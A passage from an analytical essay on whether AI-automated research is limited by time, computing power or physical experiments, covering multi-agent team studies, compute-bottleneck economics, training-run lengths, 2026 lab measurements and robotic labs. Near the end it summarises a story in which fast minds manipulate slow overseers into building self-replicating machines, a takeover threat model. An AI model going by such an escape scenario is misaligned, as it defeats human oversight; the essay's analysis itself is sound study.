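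That adds up to about a century of work for one agent. The chain of steps that led to the proof can't have been longer than 88 hours, so at most one agent-hour in 10,000 was on the critical path. Many of the other hours presumably went into approaches that failed. Thousands of copies can share the search for the right argument, though checking a long argument may be slow work for one agent.

### How a team of agents divides its work

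In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a team's work ends up on the critical path. They trained a language model to act as a small company. A "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model, and the agents cooperate through a message board and shared files. During training, every agent got the same reward, based on what the team achieved before a time limit.

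To keep busy servers from distorting the results, they calculated a "derived latency" from the log of each run. Each agent has its own clock, which advances one second for every 50 tokens the agent writes or 15,000 new tokens it reads, plus the measured time its tools take. The run's duration is the latest time on any agent's clock.

Across 12 benchmarks, the team with eight specialists scored about as well as a single agent that had to write the same number of tokens, in about a third of the time. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the team took 46 minutes and the single agent took 187. All of the single agent's tokens were on the critical path, compared with 26–50% of the team's on nearly every benchmark. If writing tokens were all that took time, those percentages would allow a two- to fourfold speedup, even though nine agents were working.

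However, the single agent in this comparison had to keep going until it had written as much as the whole team, even if it would otherwise have stopped sooner. Compared with an ordinary single agent, the team wrote four to eight times as many tokens on 11 of the 12 benchmarks and took 0.7 to 2.6 times as long. So the main benefit of the extra copies was a better answer, though the team did finish sooner than an ordinary agent on a document-search benchmark.

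The twelfth benchmark, HealthBench, has health questions that take less than three minutes to answer. The team took three times as long as the single agent on these questions, because hiring and planning took up so much of the run.

The scores show which work benefited from more agents:

| Benchmark | One agent | Up to 2 specialists | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional tasks) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
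| IMO-ProofBench Advanced (olympiad proofs) | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing software) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% |
| ProgramBench (building programs) | 30.6% | 31.8% | 31.1% | 31.2% |

Performance on professional tasks kept improving as the team grew. On the coding benchmarks, eight specialists did no better than one agent, and sometimes worse, although using two helped on SWE-Bench Pro.

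How the teams learned to organise software projects may help explain this. Early in training, 71% of their plans gave different agents different components to write. By the end only 36% did, and in about half of the plans one agent owned the code while others tested and reviewed it. Perhaps the components of a program depend on each other too much for different agents to write them separately. If so, much of the writing must be done serially, even though it looks divisible.

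The amount of code also grew much more slowly than the team. Zarov and colleagues found that in long projects, lines of code rose roughly as the 0.41 power of the number of specialists, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. The factor was only 1.9 in projects with a fixed specification and 3.9 in open-ended ones. These figures somewhat understate what a specialist adds because they don't count the CEO, who may also write code. They still fit Gustafson's point that extra workers are most useful when the job can grow.

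### When more agents make things worse

The software engineer Fred Brooks warned in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, and everybody has more colleagues to talk to. Teams of AI agents can have similar trouble. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains level off or reverse as the number of agents grows. The explanations include duplicated output, too little variety among the agents and the work of coordinating them.

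How fast coordination time grows with team size depends on which agents talk to each other. Suppose each line of communication takes up a fraction c of an agent's time. If all n agents talk to each other, each spends c(n − 1) of its time on coordination. If they report through a hierarchy, the average is 2c(n − 1)/n, which is always less than 2c. In the long projects that Zarov and colleagues studied, a CEO with one specialist spent 12% of the team's working time on coordination. At that rate, nine agents would spend 96% of their time on coordination if they all talked to each other, and 21% in a hierarchy. Teams of nine actually spent 30%, so they avoided most of the extra coordination that would be needed if every agent talked to every other.

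They needed training to do so. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same kind of company without this training, each scored worse on 12 of 16 benchmarks than it had alone. This may be partly because those models were unfamiliar with the software.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found much larger losses on serial work. They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, all with the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a central coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task set in a game, where each step depends on the ones before it, every kind of team scored between 39% and 70% lower than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance on tasks that a single agent already got right more than 45% of the time.

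Because the total budget was fixed, each member of a team had less computing than the single agent and used some of it for messages. The losses therefore show that splitting a budget is a poor way to do serial work, but not how a team would do if every member had as much computing as the single agent. That case is more relevant to an agent that is short of time but has hardware to spare.

Coordination would add little to the length of the hundred-day project. If the hundred copies spent 90% of their time coordinating during the divisible thinking, that stage would take about three hours instead of twenty minutes, and the ten days of waiting would still take up most of the time. Mistakes could add much more. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors multiply about 17-fold in teams whose members work independently, but only about fourfold when a coordinator checks the work. If the ten days are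 spent testing what the copies have built, one mistake missed before the test can add another ten days.

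## Does AI research wait on time, or on computing power?

AI research is a good test of whether an agent runs short of time or of computing power, because little of it depends on outside events such as cells growing or officials replying. A researcher thinks of a change to how a model learns, writes the code, trains a model with the change and compares it with one trained the old way. Most of the waiting is for computers to finish.

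More chips can often shorten that wait. An experiment that needs 10,000 chip-hours takes 100 hours on 100 chips, or ten hours on 1,000, as long as its critical path is shorter than ten hours. Until the critical path sets the duration, a company can use more chips to save time, or wait longer and use fewer. Beyond that point, only time is scarce, because adding chips no longer makes the experiment finish sooner.

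### One week, one year or fifty years

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 essay, compares three imaginary companies that do AI research and development (R&D). All three have the same total amount of computing, measured in years of running one Nvidia H100 chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
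| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All like the median employee of a leading AI company | Mixed, as at a leading company that has hired quickly | All like the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

NormalCorp is a leading AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over the research. Its 200,000 AI researchers work fifty times as fast as people, so one calendar year is fifty subjective years for them. Its chips are no faster than before, so in each subjective year the chips do only as much computing as 200,000 H100s would do in a calendar year. The factor of fifty includes a factor of three for working around the clock, so the researchers' serial speed is at most about seventeen times a person's.

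In the essay, the author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of a year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week, because SlowCorp has so little time to think and so few people. If going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp makes research at least ten times as fast, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should bring a similar speedup. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to be severely slowed but AutomatedCorp to gain little has to explain the difference. The author's best guess for the second step is a factor of 20, which would fit a year of progress in algorithms into 18 days.

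Several things could explain this. Extra staff help a large team less than a small one, and the author allows for this by giving SlowCorp a fifth of NormalCorp's staff and AutomatedCorp fifty times as many as NormalCorp. If output grows as the 0.7 power of staff at the small end and the 0.3 power at the large end, each step multiplies output by about three. A week may also be too short to get anything started, and the author concedes that this probably makes the step from a week to a year bigger than the step from a year to fifty. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, while NormalCorp already has some of the best, so AutomatedCorp gains less from having more of them.

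A more serious objection is that NormalCorp may already have about the right balance of people and chips. A wheat farm would lose most of its crop if it lost nearly all its water, but a hundred times as much water would hardly help without more land. The author replies that the present balance doesn't seem special. Computing for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and researchers have kept finding uses for it. Aliens who thought fifty times more slowly than we do could run the same thought experiment and conclude that researchers as fast as humans would hardly help them.

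The essay doesn't test whether calendar time is scarce, because it tells readers to ignore one consequence of the table. AutomatedCorp could spend five of its fifty years on a single training run with 50,000 H100s. In the real world, that run would have to finish in a tenth of a year on 2.5 million H100s, which is possible only if it can be spread over that many chips. The comparison therefore assumes that the length of an experiment is never set by steps that must happen one after another.

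### A ceiling set by computing power

Economists have a standard formula for the farmer's problem, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies it to AI research. A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more hardware. The formula is

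Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, L is the amount of research labour and K is the computing power available for experiments. All three equal 1 today. The weight α is one half, so labour and computing power matter equally at the start, and ρ describes how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2, an unlimited number of researchers, however clever, could therefore speed up progress by a factor of at most 0.5^(−5), or 32.

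The table below adds the pace that the formula gives for AutomatedCorp. This pace is based on 2,500 times the labour, because there are fifty times as many researchers and each works fifty times as fast. It does not account for their higher quality.

| ρ | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Pace with 2,500 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 5 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 12 |
| −0.15 | 102 | 17 |
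| −0.1 | 1,024 | 24 |
| 0 | None | 50 |

Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI cited an estimate for American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, as a reason to expect limited computing power to stop a software intelligence explosion early. The SlowCorp essay's best guess of a twentyfold speedup requires a ρ between −0.15 and −0.1, just outside the economists' range. A small change in ρ is therefore enough to turn a fivefold speedup into a twentyfold one.

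There are good reasons not to apply the estimates from factories to AI research. They mostly describe what happens within a year or so when the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, but in AI research it would change by a factor of thousands. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to use whatever is plentiful, and estimates of ρ are closer to zero. The factory estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not faster or cleverer ones. In a survey that the essay cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

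Researchers can also get more experiments out of the same chips by finding better algorithms. An algorithm that needs half the computing lets them run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. Algorithms have kept improving even though the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models has been falling, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade. This counts against the usual objection that only experiments of that size matter and that better algorithms don't make room for more of them.

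In the comments on the SlowCorp essay, its author suggested that a company could also train smaller models on purpose. Its largest run might be a thousand times smaller, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress, but it could run far more experiments near that new maximum size. A commenter found this plausible but still defended the rejoinder, asking whether anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Such small models may be too weak to show whether the idea works.

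The reply I find hardest to get around concerns the starting point, and it comes from a comment on the CES essay.

  

The formula gives a ceiling on the pace of progress relative to today only if today's mix of labour and computing happens to be balanced, and computing has been growing much faster than labour. Suppose the world had today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a normal employee. If Bob set his own labour as L = 1, he would conclude from the formula that no amount of help could make progress more than a few times faster. Real companies, with thousands of researchers, exceed that limit by a wide margin.

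The essay's own estimate of ρ is between −0.2 and 0. The essay gives a 10–40% chance that AI software could improve by a factor of 100,000 in less than a year without more hardware.

### Research that can't be divided

In the CES formula, fifty researchers provide the same amount of labour as one researcher who works fifty times as fast. Trammell (2026) distinguishes between the two in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He starts from the fact that a second identical factory doubles output, while a second copy of the same paper is worth almost nothing. More researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and combine the results.

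Standard growth models allow any speed of progress, given enough researchers. Trammell's counterexample is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do that in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

He uses the term *parallelization technology* for anything that lets people or agents work on a problem at the same time. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at once and software that coordinates a team of AI agents. The effective amount of research is then the research effort available or the amount that current parallelization technology can use, whichever is smaller. The training that Zarov and colleagues gave their teams of agents would count as a small advance in this technology.

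AI research has two limits of this kind. One is the *serial depth* of experiments, meaning the computations within them that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but shortening each one requires something else, such as faster chips. The other limit is coordination. Automated researchers can start with identical knowledge and share their records instantly, so Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time gain in coordination. But identical researchers tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

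Progress after automation depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, progress accelerates as the older models predict. If it grows more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If parallelization technology improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

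Trammell doesn't estimate which case is most likely. He thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so we can learn little about the other limit from past growth rates. His argument also describes a shortage that neither more chips nor more agents would relieve. An agent facing that shortage would be short of time, at least until it found a better way to divide the work.

### How long a training run lasts

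Training a large model is usually the longest single wait in AI research. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. *gw's Shortform* (2026) puts outside estimates for the largest runs at three to four months.

Some of that time reflects a shortage of chips. GPT-4's run took roughly 2.4 million chip-days, and ten times as many chips could in principle have finished it in ten days. But companies rarely have chips to spare. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips in early 2025 and that a run of 10^27 operations would have tied up around half of them for three months. He called that "pretty irresponsible", because the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments.

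Training is partly serial because the computer must run the model on one batch of text and adjust the weights before it can start on the next. Thousands of chips can share a batch, and larger batches reduce the number of updates needed, but beyond a certain size, making a batch larger hardly improves each update. If each update takes at least a second, a run of 100,000 updates would take about 28 hours or longer, however many chips it used.

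That floor is well below three months, but some current runs may be closer to it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At the rate the SlowCorp essay assumes, 10^26 operations take 30 million H100-hours, or 12.5 days on 100,000 H100s. On NormalCorp's 10 million H100s, they would take three hours if the work divided perfectly. If the run had a floor of 28 hours, however, most of those chips would not help to shorten it. Time would then limit this run, and the company could use the remaining chips for others.

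The length of training runs is part of a dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. They forecast that AI research would go about 25 times as fast once AI matched the best human researchers, and 250 times as fast once it far surpassed them. Steve Newman, one of the creators of the program that became Google Docs, called the scenario a bet against Amdahl's law. To fit a year of research into a 25th of the time, everything that can't be accelerated has to take no more than about two weeks, and a 250-fold speedup reduces that limit to a day and a half. If each year's progress required completing one three-month training run, research could go at most four times as fast.

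But researchers don't have to wait for the three-month run to finish. They can learn from shorter runs, or start the next run before the last one ends. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. New models can evidently arrive every month or two, even if each takes longer than that to train. Overlapping runs produce models more often, but each run still takes just as long, and a lesson from one may come too late for the next.

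Small experiments can be very short. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports an estimate that each one-percent gain took about 16 hours of human work, enough time for 480 runs at the current speed. An agent working at fifty times human speed would do that work in 19 minutes, enough time for about ten runs. Thinking is the slow part of this contest for people, but would be much less so for a fast agent. Whether *AI 2027*'s speedups are possible depends largely on how much of what researchers learn from two-minute runs also holds for three-month ones.

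### What the companies measured in 2026

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent. Before June, the agents ran for less time than the people worked. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. OpenAI cautions that its computing power had grown a great deal too, so the record doesn't show that the agents were responsible.

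Better evidence that computing was scarce came from a security restriction. On 7 August OpenAI limited work on its Astra model because it might be dangerously good at hacking. In the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Many of those chips would have stood idle if researchers had mostly been waiting for earlier results, so they evidently had useful experiments that they had lacked the chips to run.

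In November, an update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, though researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Success ranged from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models, so an agent-workday is worth less than a human one on many tasks. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of the tasks agents could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* implied.

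The November update also allows a rough comparison between the value of computing and labour. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its headcount. If those losses are equally bad, and progress depends on computing to the power a and headcount to the power b, then 0.7^a = 0.6^b, and a is about 1.4 times b. By this measure, one percent more computing is worth about 1.4 times as much as one percent more staff. The answers are hypothetical, but they suggest that both were scarce. OpenAI could have estimated the value of time as well by asking how many weeks of delay the researchers would accept.

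OpenAI's use of agent labour had grown much more than its pace of model improvement. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that agent use rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. OpenAI's models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its version of an index that combines many benchmarks. That is about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. However, most of the extra agent labour is recent and may have gone into models that the index doesn't yet include.

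Anthropic's acceleration looks larger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks investigating it. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's estimate that the company's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. It saw no significant bottleneck in computing, data or algorithms for the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind several times about particular bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

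The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, 12 times the labour produced only 1.9 times the progress. That would put ρ at about −0.9 in the CES formula, and extra labour alone could speed up progress only slightly more than twofold. Computing power would already be a severe bottleneck. More likely, the employees overestimated their productivity, or the gain was too recent to affect the progress figure, which covers a whole year.

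In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. OpenAI measures how well it has learned by its *log-perplexity*, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

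OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and only partly to AI, which contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. gw suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research and unused computing power at once. If so, good ideas went unused until a large training run succeeded, and faster thinking would have helped mainly by making that run work sooner. The acceleration also looks larger because earlier progress was slow. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's models improved mostly through later stages of training.

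Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in model capabilities. This favours the view that a company can make rapid progress without ever-larger training runs. But he also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. Most of the 2026 evidence fits a milder version of the compute-bottleneck view, in which AI labour speeds up research but chips remain valuable. None of it measures how much a company would gain from an extra month with the same total computing power.

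### Telling time and computing apart

METR has used the NanoGPT speedrun to compare agents with people. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. That budget covered both running the agent and its experiments. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. Because the test measures resources only in dollars, it can't show whether an agent would have done better with more chips or with more hours.

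Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem, such as the speedrun, for a fixed period. This would show at what point extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. To separate the effect of time from that of computing, the experimenters would also have to vary the period while keeping total computing the same, as the SlowCorp table does.

An experiment could give one group of agents 100 machines for an hour and another group one machine for 100 hours. At two minutes a run, each group could do 3,000 training runs. The first would have to do them in 30 rounds of 100, while the second could learn from every run before starting the next. Both groups would need the same token limit, so that the second didn't win just by thinking more. If they did equally well, computing power would be the scarce resource rather than time. If the second group did much better,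 running experiments in sequence would matter, and time would be scarce in its own right.

A third group, with 200 machines for an hour, would show how much extra computing power helps when the time stays the same. A fourth group could use a faster version of the same model to show how much of the hour the agents had spent thinking. Repeating the test with models that take a day to train would show whether the answer changes with longer runs.

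## How long do physical experiments take, and can thinking replace them?

Extra chips can shorten many AI research experiments. But laboratory experiments in biology and chemistry also include physical processes, such as cells growing or a powder baking in a furnace, which take just as long however many chips the agent has.

Such an experiment has five parts. A researcher designs it, queues for instruments and supplies, prepares the samples, leaves the process to run, and analyses the results. Suppose a project needs n rounds, and each round builds on the one before. Its duration is then

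T = n × (design + queueing + handling + process + analysis)

A fast agent shortens design and analysis. Robots shorten handling, and also queueing if they work through the night. The shortest possible duration is then the number of rounds multiplied by the time the physical process takes in each round. To go faster than that, the agent has to use fewer rounds or find a quicker process that answers the same question.

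In *AI accelerating scientific discovery*, Meyer recalls developing catheters that measure oxygen in the blood. He spent a day designing each experiment, an hour running it in a bath of fluid and another day analysing the results. With eight-hour days, that makes 17 hours. An agent working at fifty times human speed would do the design and analysis in 19 minutes, but the experiment would still take an hour. The total would be an hour and 19 minutes, about 13 times as fast.

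In much of biology, thinking takes a smaller share of the schedule, so by Amdahl's law, speeding it up saves less time overall. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives the example of a project in which reading and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and in some disease models the mice show nothing useful until they are old.

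However, biology doesn't account for all of the remaining 95%. Blekhman describes a San Francisco startup, Capable, that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. It built its own mouse facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman credits the reorganised laboratory, not the AI, for the speed. That seems right, and if so, much of the usual delay was queueing.

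### More ideas than tests

A September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech suggests that many scientists already have more ideas than they can test. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 44% of the 637 scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted unusually heavy users of AI.

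One reason for the difference is that some answers are much easier to check than others. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but to check what a predicted protein does, somebody has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise treats validating AI-generated ideas as science's new bottleneck.

Robots are also still fairly limited. James Zou, who works on automated research at Stanford, told Hall that they mostly handle some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Mahajan (2026) argues in *Heuristics for lab robotics, and where its future may go* that most laboratory procedures can be automated but often aren't worth automating. A robot that moves liquids between tubes needs a new program for each task. Writing one is worthwhile if the robot will repeat the task thousands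 of times, but a researcher who needs it only twice may as well pipette by hand. An AI that writes the programs could make automation worthwhile for tasks that are repeated less often.

### Six months for five days of chemistry

In 2025 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a laboratory in Boston where robots run experiments that customers order through software. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe using this system to make a protein more cheaply. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which mixes DNA with the contents of broken-up cells so that the protein forms without living cells. The protein glows green, which makes it easy to measure.

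GPT-5 designed the mixtures for plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. Software checked that the robots could make the mixtures, the robots mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. The project tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months, including 29,527 in the six main rounds. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record.

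The mixtures usually sat at 30°C for 20 hours, but for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. Some plates had only six hours, with shaking. Six rounds of 20 hours come to five days, less than 3% of the six months. This assumes that the incubators could hold all the plates in a round at once, which may not have been true for the 146 plates in the first round. Even so, the chemistry can hardly be why the project took half a year.

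People did much of the other work. They diluted some ingredients so that the robots could dispense them accurately, bought new ones that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the cell extract. A faster model would have done little to shorten these jobs. A better-prepared laboratory might have shortened them, and the last three rounds took only two months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of the life sciences and autonomous laboratories as the way to remove it. Such laboratories could remove most of the delay here, but six rounds would still take five days.

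Testing many mixtures at once saved time. Testing all 29,527 one at a time, at 20 hours each, would have taken 67 years. More copies of GPT-5 and more robots could have increased the number of mixtures in each round, but the chemistry would have taken just as long.

It is also unclear whether testing more mixtures per round would have reduced the number of rounds. The team tested 7,502 mixtures in the first round, but the biggest improvement came in the fourth, when it tested 3,211. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) explains that the team had just given GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. The team had also improved the DNA and the cell extract, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory set the previous record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to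 his own.

One way to avoid experiments is to read about those that other people have done. Jewett's team had tested 1,231 mixtures, and GPT-5 could learn from their paper without waiting 20 hours for results. Before it had the paper, GPT-5 had also suggested the key saving in Jewett's recipe, which was to replace some expensive building blocks of RNA with cheaper precursors. It reached this good idea through reasoning and general knowledge, but finding out how well it worked still took laboratory experiments.

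### What robots can and can't shorten

AutoDNA, a system built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, leaves more of the planning to AI. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (Nakamura, 2026) describes how AutoDNA's agents read the literature, choose reagents, write the code for more than 20 instruments and adjust the procedure after seeing the results. *Nature* published the AutoDNA work on 4 November 2026. In the main demonstration, the system used 11,382 instrument operations to store data in DNA and read it back without errors. People still refilled the supplies and maintained the machines.

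*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier run, which stored and retrieved a 46-byte quotation from Stephen Hawking, took 9,365 steps and 162.9 hours, or almost seven days. That is about one step a minute, so agents that thought ten times as fast probably wouldn't have shortened the run much once the robots had started.

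Better scheduling saved a lot of time. In a different experiment, AutoDNA merged similar procedures so that a multichannel pipette could fill several tubes at once, which cut the total time from 1,434.7 minutes to 398.7. When three users wanted instruments at the same time and the heater was busy, the agents rewrote one procedure to use another machine that could hold the same temperature. All three jobs finished in 303.9 minutes instead of 472.7.

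The agents also tried to speed up a chemical process itself. They were improving a method that builds DNA one letter at a time, and had raised the share of strands that gained each new letter to 98.01%. When they shortened the reaction, the share fell to 97.79%. They stopped because the user had asked them to put yield before speed, but a user in a hurry might well have accepted the loss. So the 20 hours or seven days that an experiment takes today are not always a physical minimum.

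Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes new materials, works through experiments about a hundred times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams at night, everything stops and a graduate student gets an email. Meyer cites a run of 58 target materials in 17 days, or one every seven hours, and observes that the furnace still takes as long as it always did. Most of the gain presumably comes from running many samples around the clock. Working faster also didn't settle whether the materials were new. Outside researchers questioned this, and the A-Lab's 2023 paper later needed a correction.

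### The case for thinking instead

An agent that can't speed up an experiment may be able to do without it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He thinks scientists could make hundreds of such discoveries by connecting facts already in the literature. If he is right, a lack of thinking, rather than a lack of experiments, has often held science back.

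Thinking can also reduce the number of rounds of testing, even when the test itself gets no faster. Suppose one of 1,000 samples contains a contaminant, and a test for it takes a day. Testing the samples one after another could take 999 days. Mixing half of them together, testing the mixture, and repeatedly halving whichever group contains the contaminant takes ten days. Ten tests run at the same time can find it in one day if the samples are numbered from 0 to 999 in binary, which needs ten digits. The first mixture contains every sample whose first digit is 1, the second every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. Reading each positive result as 1 and each negative result as 0 gives the contaminated sample's number.

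Current agents are not good at choosing experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading agents 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and scored their answers against what the laboratories had decided. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. No agent met more than 9% of the criteria for designing experiments, or any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

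In one task, a compound that kills cells also switched on a signalling pathway, and the laboratory wanted to know whether the pathway caused the deaths. Four of the five agents proposed the right test but put it second on their list. When Reilly and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to put first whichever experiment could distinguish a cause from a side effect, it did. They conclude that the agents have the knowledge but don't reliably use it. Their company sells data for training such agents, so it has an interest in finding a gap, and the laboratory's decision may not always have been the best one. Putting the best experiment second wastes weeks if experiments take that long and run one at a time, but it wastes only materials if the laboratory can run both at once.

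A third method is to measure something that changes sooner than the outcome of interest. Doctors can see within weeks whether a drug lowers blood pressure, but may need years to see whether it prevents strokes. Amodei hopes for a reliable measure of ageing, because without one, testing an anti-ageing drug could take decades.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) contains the most ambitious version of the argument. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagines a world where the average person is as clever as our cleverest students and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, at one bit a second. After a month and a half the bits form a picture, and the whole civilisation studies it for the ten years before the next one arrives. By the third picture, physicists have a rough theory of the universe the pictures came from, and the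 fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

The senders turn out to be slow and not very intelligent, and our universe is a simulation on their computer. People learn the senders' language and physics, get onto their internet, and persuade one of them to mix the contents of some vials that arrive by post. The mixture produces tiny machines that build better machines. All this takes half a billion years for the people and three days for the senders.

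The senders represent us, and the people represent a fast AI. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame.

He concedes that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data, but argues that scientists are very far from it. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty bits could therefore pick out one theory from a million equally likely ones, and a single plate in the Ginkgo experiment gave hundreds of measurements. By this reckoning, scientists run far more experiments than an ideal reasoner would need.

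### What thinking can't settle

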